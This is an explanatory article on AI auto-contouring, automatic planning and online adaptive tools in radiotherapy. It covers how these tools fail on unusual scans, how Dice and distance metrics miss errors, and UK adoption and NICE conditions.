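# AI tools in radiotherapy: how they fail, how they show uncertainty, and how a department returns to the standard workflow

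## The standard radiotherapy workflow and the steps that AI tools take over

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation. In external-beam radiotherapy, the most common form, a linear accelerator aims beams of X-rays at the tumour from outside the body. The beams damage healthy tissue as well as cancer, so staff first use scans of the patient to work out where the tumour lies, which organs surround it and how the beams should cross. For decades, people did most of this by hand. Many departments now use AI tools to outline organs, compute treatment plans or adapt a plan to the patient's anatomy on the day of treatment.

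About 40% of people with cancer in England had radiotherapy between 2013 and 2019, according to national statistics in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. With that many patients, a tool that makes the same mistake every time can harm many more people than a single human error can.

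### One patient, from scan to last treatment

The example in this section is a man with prostate cancer in a British hospital. Job titles and the division of labour vary between countries, but the steps follow much the same order everywhere.

**Planning scan.** Therapeutic radiographers, the staff who run the scanners and treatment machines, lay him on a flat couch in the position he will hold at every treatment and take a CT scan. The scan is a stack of slices, each a grid of voxels (3D pixels) of perhaps 1 × 1 × 3 mm. The planning software estimates tissue density from the number stored in each voxel. Everyone who works on the case afterwards starts from this scan, even if a pocket of gas had changed the shape of his rectum that morning.

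**Contouring.** Staff then outline the target and the nearby organs, slice by slice. In NICE's pathway, a clinical oncologist (a doctor who treats cancer with radiation and drugs) usually draws the target, while technologists, radiographers or dosimetrists (specialists in planning the dose) may draw the organs. Doctors do more of the contouring elsewhere. In a survey of radiotherapy staff in German-speaking countries, 70% of the 163 respondents said that physicians were responsible for contouring the organs (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025, *Contouring in transition*).

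An organ at risk (OAR) is a healthy organ near the target whose dose the staff must limit. For this man, the OARs are the bladder, the rectum and the heads of the thigh bones. The clinical target volume (CTV) is the visible tumour plus the tissue that may hold tumour cells, here the prostate and perhaps the seminal vesicles. The planner receives a set of labelled shapes, which represent the man's organs for the rest of the process.

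**Prescription.** The oncologist prescribes a dose in grays. One gray (Gy) is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The dose is split into fractions, one per treatment session, to give healthy tissue time to repair itself between sessions. Our patient gets 60 Gy in 20 fractions, which is 3 Gy each weekday for four weeks. The prescription also sets limits for the organs at risk, such as how much of the rectum may receive a high dose.

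**Margins.** The prostate shifts as the bladder and rectum fill and empty, and the patient cannot be positioned identically at all 20 fractions. The planner therefore expands the CTV by a margin, often 5 to 10 mm, to make the planning target volume (PTV). The department sizes that margin for movement and set-up error, so a contouring mistake uses up margin meant for those. A contouring mistake also misdirects the dose in the same way at every fraction, whereas much of the set-up error varies from day to day and partly averages out.

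**Planning.** A dosimetrist or medical physicist enters the objectives, and an optimiser searches for beam shapes and intensities that meet them. The contours are its only information about the organs. If the rectum's outline stops two slices short, the optimiser does not penalise dose to the missing part. A human planner offers some protection, because one who cannot get the rectal dose down after several attempts may well check the outline.

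**Review.** The oncologist examines the dose on the scan and approves the plan. A physicist then checks that the plan uses the right scan, prescription and machine settings, and recalculates the dose independently. For complex plans, the physicist often also has the machine deliver the plan to a detector with no patient present. This measurement tests whether the machine delivers the dose the software computed, so it would not detect that a plan irradiates the wrong tissue.

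**Delivery.** At each fraction, the radiographers take a quick scan on the treatment machine, usually a cone-beam CT. They line it up with the planning scan, move the couch to match, and then treat the patient. They can overlay the contours on the day's image, so they are the last people who can notice that a contour does not fit. If they notice on the sixth day, the man has already had 15 Gy.

### Measuring a contour and a plan

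To compare two contours of the same organ, researchers and departments mostly use the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). For contours A and B, counted in voxels:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the true CTV has 1,000 voxels, and a tool's contour covers 900 of them, misses the 100 at one end and includes nothing outside the CTV. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 900 / (900 + 1,000), or about 0.95, which most people would call excellent agreement.

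For a target, planners use a different number, D98%, which is the dose that at least 98% of the volume receives. To find it, the software ranks the voxels from the highest dose to the lowest and reads off the value 98% of the way down the list. D98% is a near-minimum dose, and it must typically reach at least 95% of the prescription, or 57 Gy for our patient.

If the plan gives 60 Gy to everything inside the tool's contour and 40 Gy to the 100 missed voxels, D98% for the tool's contour is 60 Gy and the plan passes. But only 90% of the true CTV receives 60 Gy, so its D98% is 40 Gy. The plan report shows 60 Gy because the software can only calculate from the contour it has. This example is simplified and ignores the margin and the gradual fall of dose at the edge.

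The Dice coefficient also depends on size. Shifting a box-shaped contour sideways by one voxel gives a score of 0.95 if the box is 20 voxels wide, but 0.75 if it is 4 voxels wide. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists and clinical oncologists, describes such geometric measures as easy to calculate but of "very limited clinical relevance" in its *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024). It wants departments to compare doses as well.

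### Three degrees of replacement

AI could in principle be used at almost any of these steps. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, a 2024 position note by Langmack and Lane for the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, lists eight possible uses, including the decision to treat, contouring, planning, plan checks and the prediction of machine breakdowns. Langmack and Lane wrote that little of this had moved beyond research and development at the time, and that contouring was the main area of actual use.

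Current auto-contouring tools are neural networks trained on scans in which people had already assigned each voxel to an organ. They predict a label for every voxel in a new scan, and these labels determine the outlines. Planning tools predict a dose distribution or steer the optimiser. Other tools compute a synthetic CT, a CT-like image made from an MRI or cone-beam scan, so that staff can calculate dose without a new CT.

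The risk an AI tool adds depends heavily on which steps the department lets it replace. In the most limited use, the tool produces a draft that staff edit, and the rest of the workflow stays the same. In a fully automated workflow, software draws the contours and creates the plan in one run, and people review the result once, at the end. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff use software to redraw the contours and change the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch. The table below shows where people still work with the contours in a typical version of each workflow.

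| | Standard workflow | Draft that staff edit | Fully automated workflow | Online adaptive radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outlines the organs slice by slice | Yes | Corrections only | No | Corrections only, in minutes |
| Someone reviews the contours before planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in minutes |
| A planner builds the plan on them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone approves the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the one final review | Yes, in minutes |
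| A physicist can measure the plan on the machine first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When staff edit an AI draft instead of drawing the contours themselves, they may inspect the scan less closely. Anyone who outlines a rectum by hand has to look at every slice of it, and will probably notice a hip implant or swollen lymph node that a reviewer can scroll past if nobody has mentioned it. Legally, little changes, because whoever approves the contours is responsible for their use. But the Royal College of Radiologists treats reviewing as a different skill from drawing, and warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

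Users surveyed by Vorbach and colleagues differed widely on how much correction contours need. Some 11% said that they could accept 80–100% of organ contours unchanged, while 17% said that four cases in five needed correction. Answers did not differ significantly between products, professions or types of hospital, so the spread may come partly from how strict each reviewer is.

A fully automated workflow also removes the handover between contouring and planning. In the standard workflow, a second person, the planner, works with the contours for some time and has a practical reason to distrust an odd one. In the automated workflow, a bad contour goes straight into the optimiser, and the final reviewer receives a plan that fits it. The dose conforms closely to the outlined target and D98% looks fine, as in the example above. To catch the error, the reviewer has to set the plan aside and check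 the outlines against the anatomy, at a stage when the work looks finished.

Online adaptation involves more people but gives them less time. The patient cannot lie still indefinitely, and his bladder fills while the staff deliberate. They cannot measure the new plan on the machine first because he is lying on it, so the physics check has to be a second calculation, which uses the same contours. The one advantage is that a mistake in a single day's contours affects only that day's fraction, 3 of our patient's 60 Gy, whereas a mistake in the original plan affects every fraction. This advantage disappears if the tool repeats the mistake every day.

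A failure mode is a specific way in which a step can go wrong, including its cause and effect. For example, an implant causes streaks on a man's scan, the tool contours only part of his rectum, and the plan overdoses the rest. Commissioning is the local testing of a tool before staff use it on patients. It has to be local because a tool's performance depends on how closely the department's scans and patients resemble the training data. A fallback is a prepared alternative for one patient or one session, such as contouring this man's scan by hand or treating with the original plan that day. A rollback takes the tool, or one version of it, out of use altogether and returns the department to the previous version or to the standard workflow.

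### How many departments use them

The best count of AI use in radiotherapy comes from the United Kingdom, where the head of every cancer centre answers an annual census. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, found that 81% of centres used AI to contour tumours, organs at risk or both, while 35% used it for quality assurance and plan checks. The share of centres using AI for any purpose was 100% in Wales, 83% in England, 60% in Scotland and 50% in Northern Ireland, but the smaller nations have so few centres that one department can change their percentages considerably.

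The rate of growth is less certain. The Royal College of Radiologists' press summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, compared the 81% with 63% in 2024. But an earlier briefing from the Royal College of Radiologists (2025) described the same 63% as centres that deployed AI tools "within the past year". If the briefing is correct, total use in 2024 was at least 63%, and it has risen by at most 18 percentage points since then.

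It is also unclear how much of this is tumour contouring. According to a footnote in the census, auto-contouring of organs at risk is the less common use. That seems inconsistent with a survey that Vorbach and colleagues ran in mid-2024. In their survey, 65.7% of respondents used AI contouring routinely, and over 90% of those users applied it to organs in the head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Only 56% had a product that could outline targets, and only 40% of those found that it saved time. However, only 12% of the people invited took part in the survey, and several of them may work in the same department.

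The American evidence is even more limited. *Adoption, Perceptions, and Barriers to Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Oncology* (Sohn, 2026) cites an earlier survey that put AI use at 35–60%. Sohn's own survey, distributed at the 2025 meeting of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and on a university mailing list, had 34 self-selected respondents, of whom 82% used AI tools and 79% used auto-contouring.

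Nearly all of these numbers concern contouring, mostly in the form where AI replaces the least of the standard workflow. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026), a trade report on a King's College London study of five English centres, describes this form, in which the tool makes a first draft of the organs at risk and experts keep oversight. There is much less evidence on automatic planning and online adaptation, and the census's chart of AI tools has no separate entry for either. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (July 2026), a review, describes wide clinical use of AI planning as still limited and reliant on simple methods, with the more advanced systems mostly confined to the large academic centres that built them. The review also reports that synthetic CT makes online adaptation easier, but it gives no count of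 the departments that use online adaptation.

### What NICE allowed, and on what terms

Most of the British growth has happened since September 2023, when NICE provisionally allowed the NHS to use nine auto-contouring products while their developers gathered more evidence. Each product first had to pass the NHS's standard assessment of digital tools. A trained professional must also review every contour, and edit it where necessary, before anyone uses it to plan treatment. Two other products had promising evidence but lacked regulatory approval.

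The committee judged the risk under human review to be low, partly because neither the studies nor its clinical experts had reported any adverse events. This is weak support, because 52 of the 79 studies were conference abstracts and only four of the eleven products had any analysis of dose. NICE listed contouring errors and adverse events among the things developers still had to measure, and also wanted to know how often they updated their software and how the updates affected performance.

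The products cost between £4 and £50 per plan. NICE calculated that, if a senior radiographer does the contouring, the cheapest product has to save about 4 minutes per plan to pay for itself and the most expensive about 47. The experts expected savings of 10 to 30 minutes. Time spent on the required human review counts against the saving, so a department that pays the top price has a financial reason to review quickly.

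Developers had to confirm every year that they were collecting the evidence. Under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring*, NICE would withdraw the guidance if developers failed to meet its monitoring conditions, and after three years it would assess whether the NHS should adopt the products routinely. NICE has since renumbered the guidance HTG695 but kept its date of 27 September 2023. Counted from publication, the three years ended on 27 September 2026. In May 2026 the topic was on NICE's *Awaiting development* list, which suggests that the review was queued but had not begun.

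## How automatic contouring fails

Most serious auto-contouring errors start with a scan that differs from those used to train the tool. The patient may be lying at an angle, have a metal plate in the jaw or have swallowed barium before the scan. The tool still returns a full set of outlines. Other errors recur in every patient because the tool defines an organ differently from the department.

### From scan to outline

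A developer trains the network by having it label every voxel in scans that people have already outlined. The training software compares these labels with the human ones and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the disagreement. After many rounds, the developer freezes the weights. For each voxel in a new scan, the network uses these weights to calculate a score for each possible label from the surrounding pattern of brightness. The software picks the highest-scoring label, traces the edge of each labelled region and sends the outlines to the planning system. It labels every voxel, however unusual the scan, and a wrong label can score as highly as a correct one.

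*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) evaluates DLC Expert, a two-stage commercial product from Mirada. A 14-layer network first labels all the organs roughly, at low resolution. A separate 10-layer network for each organ then uses the rough labels and the original scan to produce the final contour. If the first network puts the brainstem in the wrong place, the second starts from an incorrect label. Because each organ has its own final network, neighbouring contours can overlap or leave a gap unless a later step corrects them.

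Labelling voxel by voxel also produces mistakes that people rarely make. The Royal College of Radiologists lists missing slices, holes inside organs and disconnected pieces among the common errors. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports liver contours in fragments even where the organ's edge was clear on the scan, and suggests that developers penalise fragments more heavily during training. Another product drew overlapping liver and stomach contours and rejected neither.

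### What sets off a failure

A patient's position can affect the contours because the network was trained mostly on organs at one angle. In one of Temple and Rowbottom's patients, the head had rolled by about 7 degrees, and the tool's brainstem contour was too short and in the wrong place. At a Beijing cancer hospital, patients with rectal cancer normally lie face down for the scan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, traced some errors in the target and bladder contours to scans of old or frail patients who had to lie on their backs.

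Automatic contouring can fail when surgery, disease or ordinary variation makes a patient's anatomy unusual. Another of Temple and Rowbottom's patients had a surgical plate on the mandible (the jawbone), and the tool outlined the plate and bone together. Fan and colleagues describe a patient whose stomach lay entirely on the right side of the body, level with the heart. One product left out the right and rear parts of the stomach, and a second outlined only a tiny volume lower down.

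Metal also causes streaks in the CT image around it. In a third patient, who had dental fillings, the contour of the right parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear, stopped at the level where the streaks began. Temple and Rowbottom expect fewer such failures on modern scanners, which can correct for metal, but that may be optimistic for larger implants. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested software at a hospital that corrected selected scans. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, they still report a mean Dice coefficient of 0.754 for pelvic organs in men with hip replacements, against 0.874 in men with standard anatomy.

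A normal scan can still fall outside a tool's intended use. Mirada trained its head and neck model on 698 patients scanned without contrast agent, a substance that makes particular tissues or cavities stand out. In the abdominal scans that Fan and colleagues studied, two products missed large parts of stomachs that contained barium, and a third contoured the kidneys as fragments in patients injected with iodine contrast. A fourth product had no major problem with contrast in the liver or kidneys, so the weakness seems specific to particular products and their training scans. A patient's age can also fall outside the training data. DLC Expert accepts patients of any age, but Temple and Rowbottom's 500 test patients included only one child, a two-year-old, so their results cannot support its use in children.

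Differences in contouring guidelines cause less obvious problems. The American consensus guideline for the kidney includes the renal pelvis, the funnel inside the kidney that collects urine. One product that Fan and colleagues tested always left it out. Two others always included it, as the guideline specifies, but the hospital's own staff sometimes did not. The staff's inconsistency accounted for 19 of one product's 25 kidney outliers and 18 of the other's 23.

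Each dose limit applies to a particular definition of the organ. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the heart as an example: stereotactic lung treatment, which delivers high doses in a few fractions, requires a contour of the heart and pulmonary artery together, while conventional treatment of the oesophagus uses the heart alone. If a tool trained on one definition is used where the other is needed, the contour looks neat but the dose calculated from it is misleading.

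### Counting gross failures

When Temple and Rowbottom began, there was little research on how often such failures happen, and they first had to define a failure. They took 50 patients from a clinical trial in which every oncologist had to pass a contouring check, ran DLC Expert on the scans and calculated the Dice coefficient between the tool's contours and the oncologists'. For each of four organs, they set a limit three standard deviations below the mean coefficient and counted any contour that scored below it as a gross failure. The brainstem had a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so its limit was 0.81 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.63.

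They then ran the tool on 500 more patients and compared the resulting 2,000 contours with the ones staff had drawn by hand. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about three contours would fall below the limits by chance, but 44 did. An expert inspected all 44 and judged that in 20 the manual contour was the poor one. The remaining 24, or 1.2% of the 2,000, were true failures of the tool. Unusual anatomy explained 15 of these, image artefacts 4 and the patient's position 3, while 2 had no obvious cause.

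| Organ | Mean Dice ± standard deviation, 50 patients | Limit | Share of the organ a contour could omit and still pass | True failures in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.63 | 54% | 2 (0.4%) |
| Mandible | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.85 | 26% | 11 (2.2%) |
| Left parotid | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.58 | 59% | 7 (1.4%) |
| Right parotid | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.51 | 66% | 4 (0.8%) |

The fourth column is calculated from the limits. If a contour includes nothing outside the organ and omits a fraction f of it, the Dice coefficient is 2(1 − f) / (2 − f). For the brainstem, the limit of 0.63 gives f = 0.54, so the tool could omit half the organ and the study would still count the contour as normal. The 1.2% therefore excludes every error small enough to pass these limits, including errors a reviewer would want to correct, such as a missing fifth of a parotid. Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge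 that smaller errors may still matter clinically.

The limits also make it risky to compare failure rates between organs. The mandible has the highest failure rate in the table partly because its limit is the strictest. A mandible contour with a Dice coefficient of 0.80 fails, while a right parotid contour with 0.55 passes. The mandible's limit is strict because bone is easy to see, so the tool and the oncologists agreed closely and the standard deviation was small.

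The percentage also counts contours rather than patients, and each patient had four contours. If each of the 24 failures was in a different patient, 4.8% of patients were affected. A department that uses the model for all 22 organs has more chances of a failure in each patient.

### What the measures leave out

Temple and Rowbottom also tried a distance measure, the Hausdorff distance, and found it unreliable for gross failures. To calculate it, software takes every point on one contour, finds the nearest point on the other contour and keeps the largest of these distances. It repeats the calculation in the opposite direction and takes the larger result:

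H(A, B) = max{h(A, B), h(B, A)}, where h(A, B) = max over a in A of (min over b in B of ‖a − b‖)

Researchers usually replace the largest distance with the 95th percentile, so that a few stray points do not dominate the result.

Temple and Rowbottom used a two-dimensional version, which compared the contours one slice at a time and skipped any slice where only one of the two existed. The parotid contour that stopped at the dental streaks missed the lower end of the gland, but it matched the manual contour well on the slices it covered. Its distance was therefore 7.6 mm, far below the limit of 22.8 mm. The brainstem contour in the rolled head was also too short, but its remaining slices were out of place, so its distance of 13.7 mm exceeded the limit of 11.6 mm.

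A three-dimensional calculation would do better. If the contour of a 50 mm tall gland stops 20 mm short, the missing tip is about 20 mm from the nearest part of the contour. But the 95th percentile excludes the largest 5% of distances, so it can still miss a deep, narrow error. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that none of the usual measures is likely to detect a small local error in a large organ. The maximum distance could in principle detect one, but harmless differences, such as how far a lung contour follows the small airways, tend to mask it.

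Another alternative is the surface Dice coefficient, the share of the two contour surfaces that lie within a set distance, or tolerance, of each other. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 13 measures in 49 female pelvic cases. Surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm best matched clinicians' judgement.

The ordinary Dice coefficient matched expert judgement poorly in a study by Tozuka and colleagues. They asked two oncologists and two physicists to score contours on a five-point scale, and counted a contour as a failure when at least two of the four said that the organ needed complete redrawing or that the tool had not recognised it. All 35 heart contours had a Dice coefficient above 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement, yet 4 failed. None of the 34 prostate contours failed, though only 41% were above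 0.8.

All of these measures also depend on the reference contour. Wang and colleagues compared their first-generation tool with final treatment contours from before and after the hospital had the tool. The mean Dice coefficient for organs at risk was 0.80 against contours that oncologists had drawn entirely by hand and 0.88 against contours they had made by editing the tool's drafts. The patients differed, but the software was the same. Much of the rise probably came from oncologists leaving parts of the drafts unchanged, so a hospital that scores a tool against edited drafts will overestimate its accuracy.

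### Newer studies of other products and organs

Temple and Rowbottom's 1.2% comes from one product, one hospital and four organs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more products and body regions, but they do not give a better general figure because each group defined failure differently.

Fan and colleagues compared Limbus Contour, MIM Contour ProtégéAI, Radformation AutoContour and Siemens syngo.via on scans of 111 patients, though not every product had contoured every patient. For the liver and kidneys, they called a contour an outlier if it scored more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below that product's own lower quartile, or met the equivalent limit for distance. This definition suits a search for causes, but it sets a stricter limit for products that perform more consistently. The worst liver contour among the Siemens outliers still had a Dice coefficient of 0.894, compared with 0.673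 for Radformation's worst.

The causes of the outliers are more useful than the counts. Barium was present in 10 of Limbus's 12 stomach outliers and 21 of Radformation's 25, and in all of those the stomach contour was incomplete. Radformation's liver contour extended into the heart or stomach in 12 of its 13 liver outliers, 3 of them without barium, so barium cannot be the whole explanation. These contours are good evidence that products fail differently on the same kind of scan. However, they all date from June 2021 to July 2022 and every product has changed since, so they are poor evidence about which product to buy today.

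Tozuka and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the failure rate depends on the patient. They tested a Japanese product, RatoGuide, on 69 chest and male pelvic cases, deliberately including patients with pacemakers, collapsed lungs, hip replacements, gas-filled rectums and gel spacers between prostate and rectum. Their organ-by-organ rates correspond to 6 failures in about 220 contours from typical patients (3%) and 43 in about 260 from atypical ones (16%). Aorta contours failed in 10% of typical and 60% of atypical chest cases. No pelvic contours failed in the ten men with standard anatomy. Anatomy caused 35 of the 49 failures and artefacts caused 10, the same order of causes as in Liverpool.

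The Beijing figures look closer to the original 1.2%. Wang and colleagues also used a limit of three standard deviations and report a mean failure rate of 3.30% for the first version of their in-house tool and 0.64% for its replacement. These figures warrant caution because one failure in a group of 50 patients would be 2%, so rates such as 0.33% must be based on something other than patients. Using edited contours as the reference also favours the tool.

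*Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* (2025), a study of the contouring software in the Ethos treatment system, found few failures across many body sites. The failures often occurred in patients with atypical anatomy or image artefacts. They often affected critical structures such as the spinal cord and the optic nerves, which makes the low failure rate less reassuring.

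The newer results show that a tool's failure rate depends on which patients a department treats, how it scans them and how it defines a failure, so a single rate for the tool is hard to defend. A department with many post-surgical patients is likely to see more failures than Temple and Rowbottom found, and it can predict many of them from the scan request.

### Target contours

None of these organ results carries over to targets, because the edge of a CTV is partly a decision about where invisible tumour cells might be. An organ such as the kidney has an edge, even if guidelines disagree about what lies inside it.

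In *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024) distinguish the gross tumour volume (GTV), the tumour that doctors can see or feel, from the clinical target volume (CTV) around it. To outline a GTV, an oncologist often combines CT with a physical examination and with MRI or PET, a scan that shows metabolic activity. The CTV depends on the tumour's stage, the guideline in use and how that type of cancer spreads. Much of this information is not in the planning scan, so a network that receives only the scan cannot reliably reproduce the oncologist's decisions.

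Wang and colleagues' network in Beijing, which worked from CT alone, labelled the levator ani, a muscle of the pelvic floor, as diseased lymph nodes. An MRI would have distinguished the two. In patients whose diagnostic images suggested spread to lymph nodes, the oncologists extended the target up to the nodes beside the aorta, but the network did not. Either contour may not look wrong to someone who sees only the CT. A reviewer has to know the patient's history to see that part of the target is missing.

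Accuracy scores are also lower for target volumes. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* (2025), a review of 40 studies, reports Dice coefficients of 0.71 to 0.88 for GTVs and 0.75 to 0.86 for CTVs, compared with 0.94 to 1.0 for the left lung. Some of the gap is due to size, because the same boundary error lowers the coefficient more in a small structure, and some is due to disagreement between doctors. De Biase and colleagues cite a study in which peer review led to changes in 38.5% of head and neck target volumes, most of them major. A low score may therefore reflect an error in either the network's contour or the reference contour.

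According to De Biase and colleagues, the target-contouring products on sale in 2024 covered the prostate, the breast and the lymph node regions of the neck that doctors treat as a precaution. These regions have fairly consistent borders, much like organs, which makes them easier to contour than tumours. Even so, oncologists in one breast study accepted only 83% of the CTVs as usable or as a reasonable starting point. Success with such targets is weak evidence that a tool can outline tumours. Bladder cancer is an intermediate case. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026) points out that the CTV does not always follow the bladder's outline, so a contour can fit the organ and still be the wrong target.

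### One-off and systematic errors

A failure such as a surgical plate in the mandible contour affects one patient and may not happen again for months, whereas a systematic error repeats in patient after patient. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (2026), a study of the SYNAPSE Radiotherapy tool in 120 cases, found that the brainstem contour frequently needed correction on up to three slices because it stopped short at the top and ran into the spinal cord at the bottom. The paper attributes this mainly to a different definition of where the brainstem begins and ends.

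Limits like Temple and Rowbottom's cannot reveal a systematic error, because they are calculated from the tool's own average. If a tool omits the lowest tenth of the parotid in every patient, each contour loses about 0.05 of its Dice coefficient, the mean for the reference patients falls by the same amount, and the limit falls with it. Every later contour with the same fault then passes. To find the fault, someone has to compare the tool's contours with the staff's and notice that they always differ in the same place.

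Some faults are one-off in one department and systematic in another. Of MIM's 26 kidney outliers, 25 came from scans with injected contrast, and all 25 contours were fragmented. This fault would be rare in a hospital that seldom uses contrast but common in one that injects it for every abdominal scan. A new software version can also introduce or remove a systematic error.

Systematic errors are usually smaller. They are also easier to correct once staff know about them, because the reviewer can go straight to the same few slices each time. An undiscovered systematic error does more damage than its size suggests. If the tool always omits the same end of an organ, every patient's plan leaves that end unprotected, and the department's records understate the dose the organ received.

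### Which errors change the dose

Many contouring errors make no difference to treatment. Their effect depends on how steeply the dose changes where the contour is wrong. If the dose between a prostate and a rectum falls by 3 Gy per millimetre, a contour that is 3 mm out misstates the local dose by 9 Gy. On the far side of the bladder, where the dose might change by 0.2 Gy per millimetre, the same error misstates it by 0.6 Gy. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises reviewers to concentrate on contours in areas of steep dose gradient. In stereotactic treatment, errors of a few millimetres matter almost everywhere near the target.

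The effect of a contour error also depends on the kind of dose limit. Planners limit the maximum dose to the brainstem and spinal cord, because damage at one point can disable everything below it. A contour error where the dose is highest changes that maximum directly. For a parotid, they limit the mean dose, in which local errors average out. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (2025) compared contours from 20 head and neck patients with a reference set. With unedited AI contours, the maximum brainstem dose differed from the reference by 2.99 Gy on average, and the mean dose to the left parotid by −0.48 Gy. But the brainstem difference was also 2.45 Gy with fully manual contours, so most of the discrepancy would have occurred without AI.

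Prostate treatment follows the same pattern. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) found that the bladder and femoral heads, which have clear boundaries, had almost the same dose figures with edited AI contours as with reference contours. The dose figures for the prostate and rectum were more sensitive to the choice of contours. In an older review, Baroudi and colleagues found that 78% of studies reported little or no dose difference between automatic and manual contours, while 22% reported a statistically significant difference. Such averages are a fair guide to routine cases but can easily hide a serious error in one patient.

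The harm a contouring error can cause depends on whether the contour is too large or too small. If an organ's contour is too large, the planner may reduce the target dose to protect tissue that did not need it. If it is too small, part of the organ goes unprotected. A target contour that is too small can leave tumour undertreated.

Tozuka and colleagues found that AI contours could make doses to organs at risk look higher or lower than they were. They used the dose distributions that 34 men had received and compared the bladder and rectum doses calculated with manual and AI contours. In 5 bladder cases and 7 rectum cases, a plan that met its limits with the manual contour appeared to break at least one with the AI contour, which would have caused needless replanning. In one case, the dose to the hottest 2% of the rectum exceeded the 61 Gy limit, but it was 4.25 Gy lower with the AI contour,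 so the plan appeared to pass. Because the doses were already fixed, the test could show only that a dose was misreported, not what the optimiser would have done with the AI contour.

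## How automatic planning, synthetic CT and daily adaptation fail

Automatic planning and online adaptation build the plan around the contours, so a contour error changes where the beams go. Synthetic CT supplies the tissue densities for the dose calculation. All three can fail even when the contours are perfect.

### Automatic planning

An automatic planning tool receives the scan, the contours, the prescription and the dose limits, and returns a plan that the treatment machine can deliver. Many tools work in two stages. A neural network trained on earlier patients' plans predicts the dose each voxel would receive in a typical good plan for organs of this shape. The machine cannot deliver a predicted dose directly, so an optimiser then looks for beam intensities that come close to it. In simplified form, it minimises

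Σᵢ wᵢ (dᵢ − pᵢ)², where dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ and every xⱼ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the predicted dose in voxel i, dᵢ is the dose the plan would give there, and wᵢ is the importance of that voxel. The beams consist of many small segments. Segment j has intensity xⱼ and deposits a dose of Aᵢⱼ in voxel i per unit of intensity.

Other tools start optimising without first predicting the dose. Varian's Ethos, a treatment machine built for online adaptation, works from a ranked list of goals with preset weights, whereas a human planner would adjust the weights by trial and error. Most of the failures that hospitals have described in detail involve Ethos, so they are only indirect evidence of how tools that predict dose first fail.

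Neither method checks its inputs. The calculation uses a mislabelled contour, a wrong margin or a wrong prescription as entered, and the plan can still meet every goal. *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (Zheng, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 1,000 Ethos sessions at the University of Rochester. Staff there draw contours in a different program and match them to the names in Ethos by hand. A mismatch affects every later step and is hard to detect, so both the planner and the physicist now have to check for it.

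Groot Koerkamp, Bol and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing online adaptive radiotherapy to a standard C-arm linac*, describe a margin error that would not show in the dose figures. At their hospital in Utrecht, the planning scan has 3 mm slices and the daily scan has 2 mm slices. A 15 mm margin is five slices on the planning scan but seven and a half on the daily scan, so the software rounds, and the PTV may be too short. The team now enters 16 mm at the top and 6 mm at the bottom to get at least the 15 mm and 5 mm it needs. Such errors are subtle enough that researchers have planted them in plans to test whether reviewers notice.

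A wrong prescription is even harder to detect, because planners express many goals as percentages of it. Suppose someone enters 60 Gy in 30 fractions for the prostate patient described earlier, who should have 60 Gy in 20 fractions. The plan can still give 95% of the prescribed dose to 98% of the target, but he would get 2 Gy a day instead of 3.

A plan can also be safe but worse than one a skilled planner would make. If the limit allows 20% of the rectum to receive 50 Gy, an automatic plan that gives that dose to 18% passes, even if a planner who kept trying could have reached 12%. Nobody sees the difference unless someone makes a second plan. Dose prediction does not solve this problem, because a network trained on mediocre plans will predict mediocre doses.

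The Utrecht team compared automatic and manual plans on 20 daily scans from ten former patients. Both covered a median of 99% of the target, and the automatic plans gave the rectum a mean dose about 4 Gy lower. But the automatic plans needed a median of 1,077 monitor units, the measure of machine output, against 620 for the manual plans. More monitor units usually mean a longer treatment and more stray radiation. The comparison of rectal doses is also unfair, because the software optimised its plans for the day's anatomy, while the team only recalculated the manual plans on it.

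Some bad plans are obvious. In two sessions for one Rochester patient, Ethos produced plans with hot spots above 150% of the prescribed dose, against a limit of 107%. The patient was lying 1.5 to 2 cm out of position along the couch. Ethos calculates a couch shift to realign the target when it uses the original plan, but for a new plan it leaves the patient in place and relies on the optimiser to allow for the difference. The target therefore extended past the end of the machine's 28 cm field, and the optimiser could not meet its goals there.

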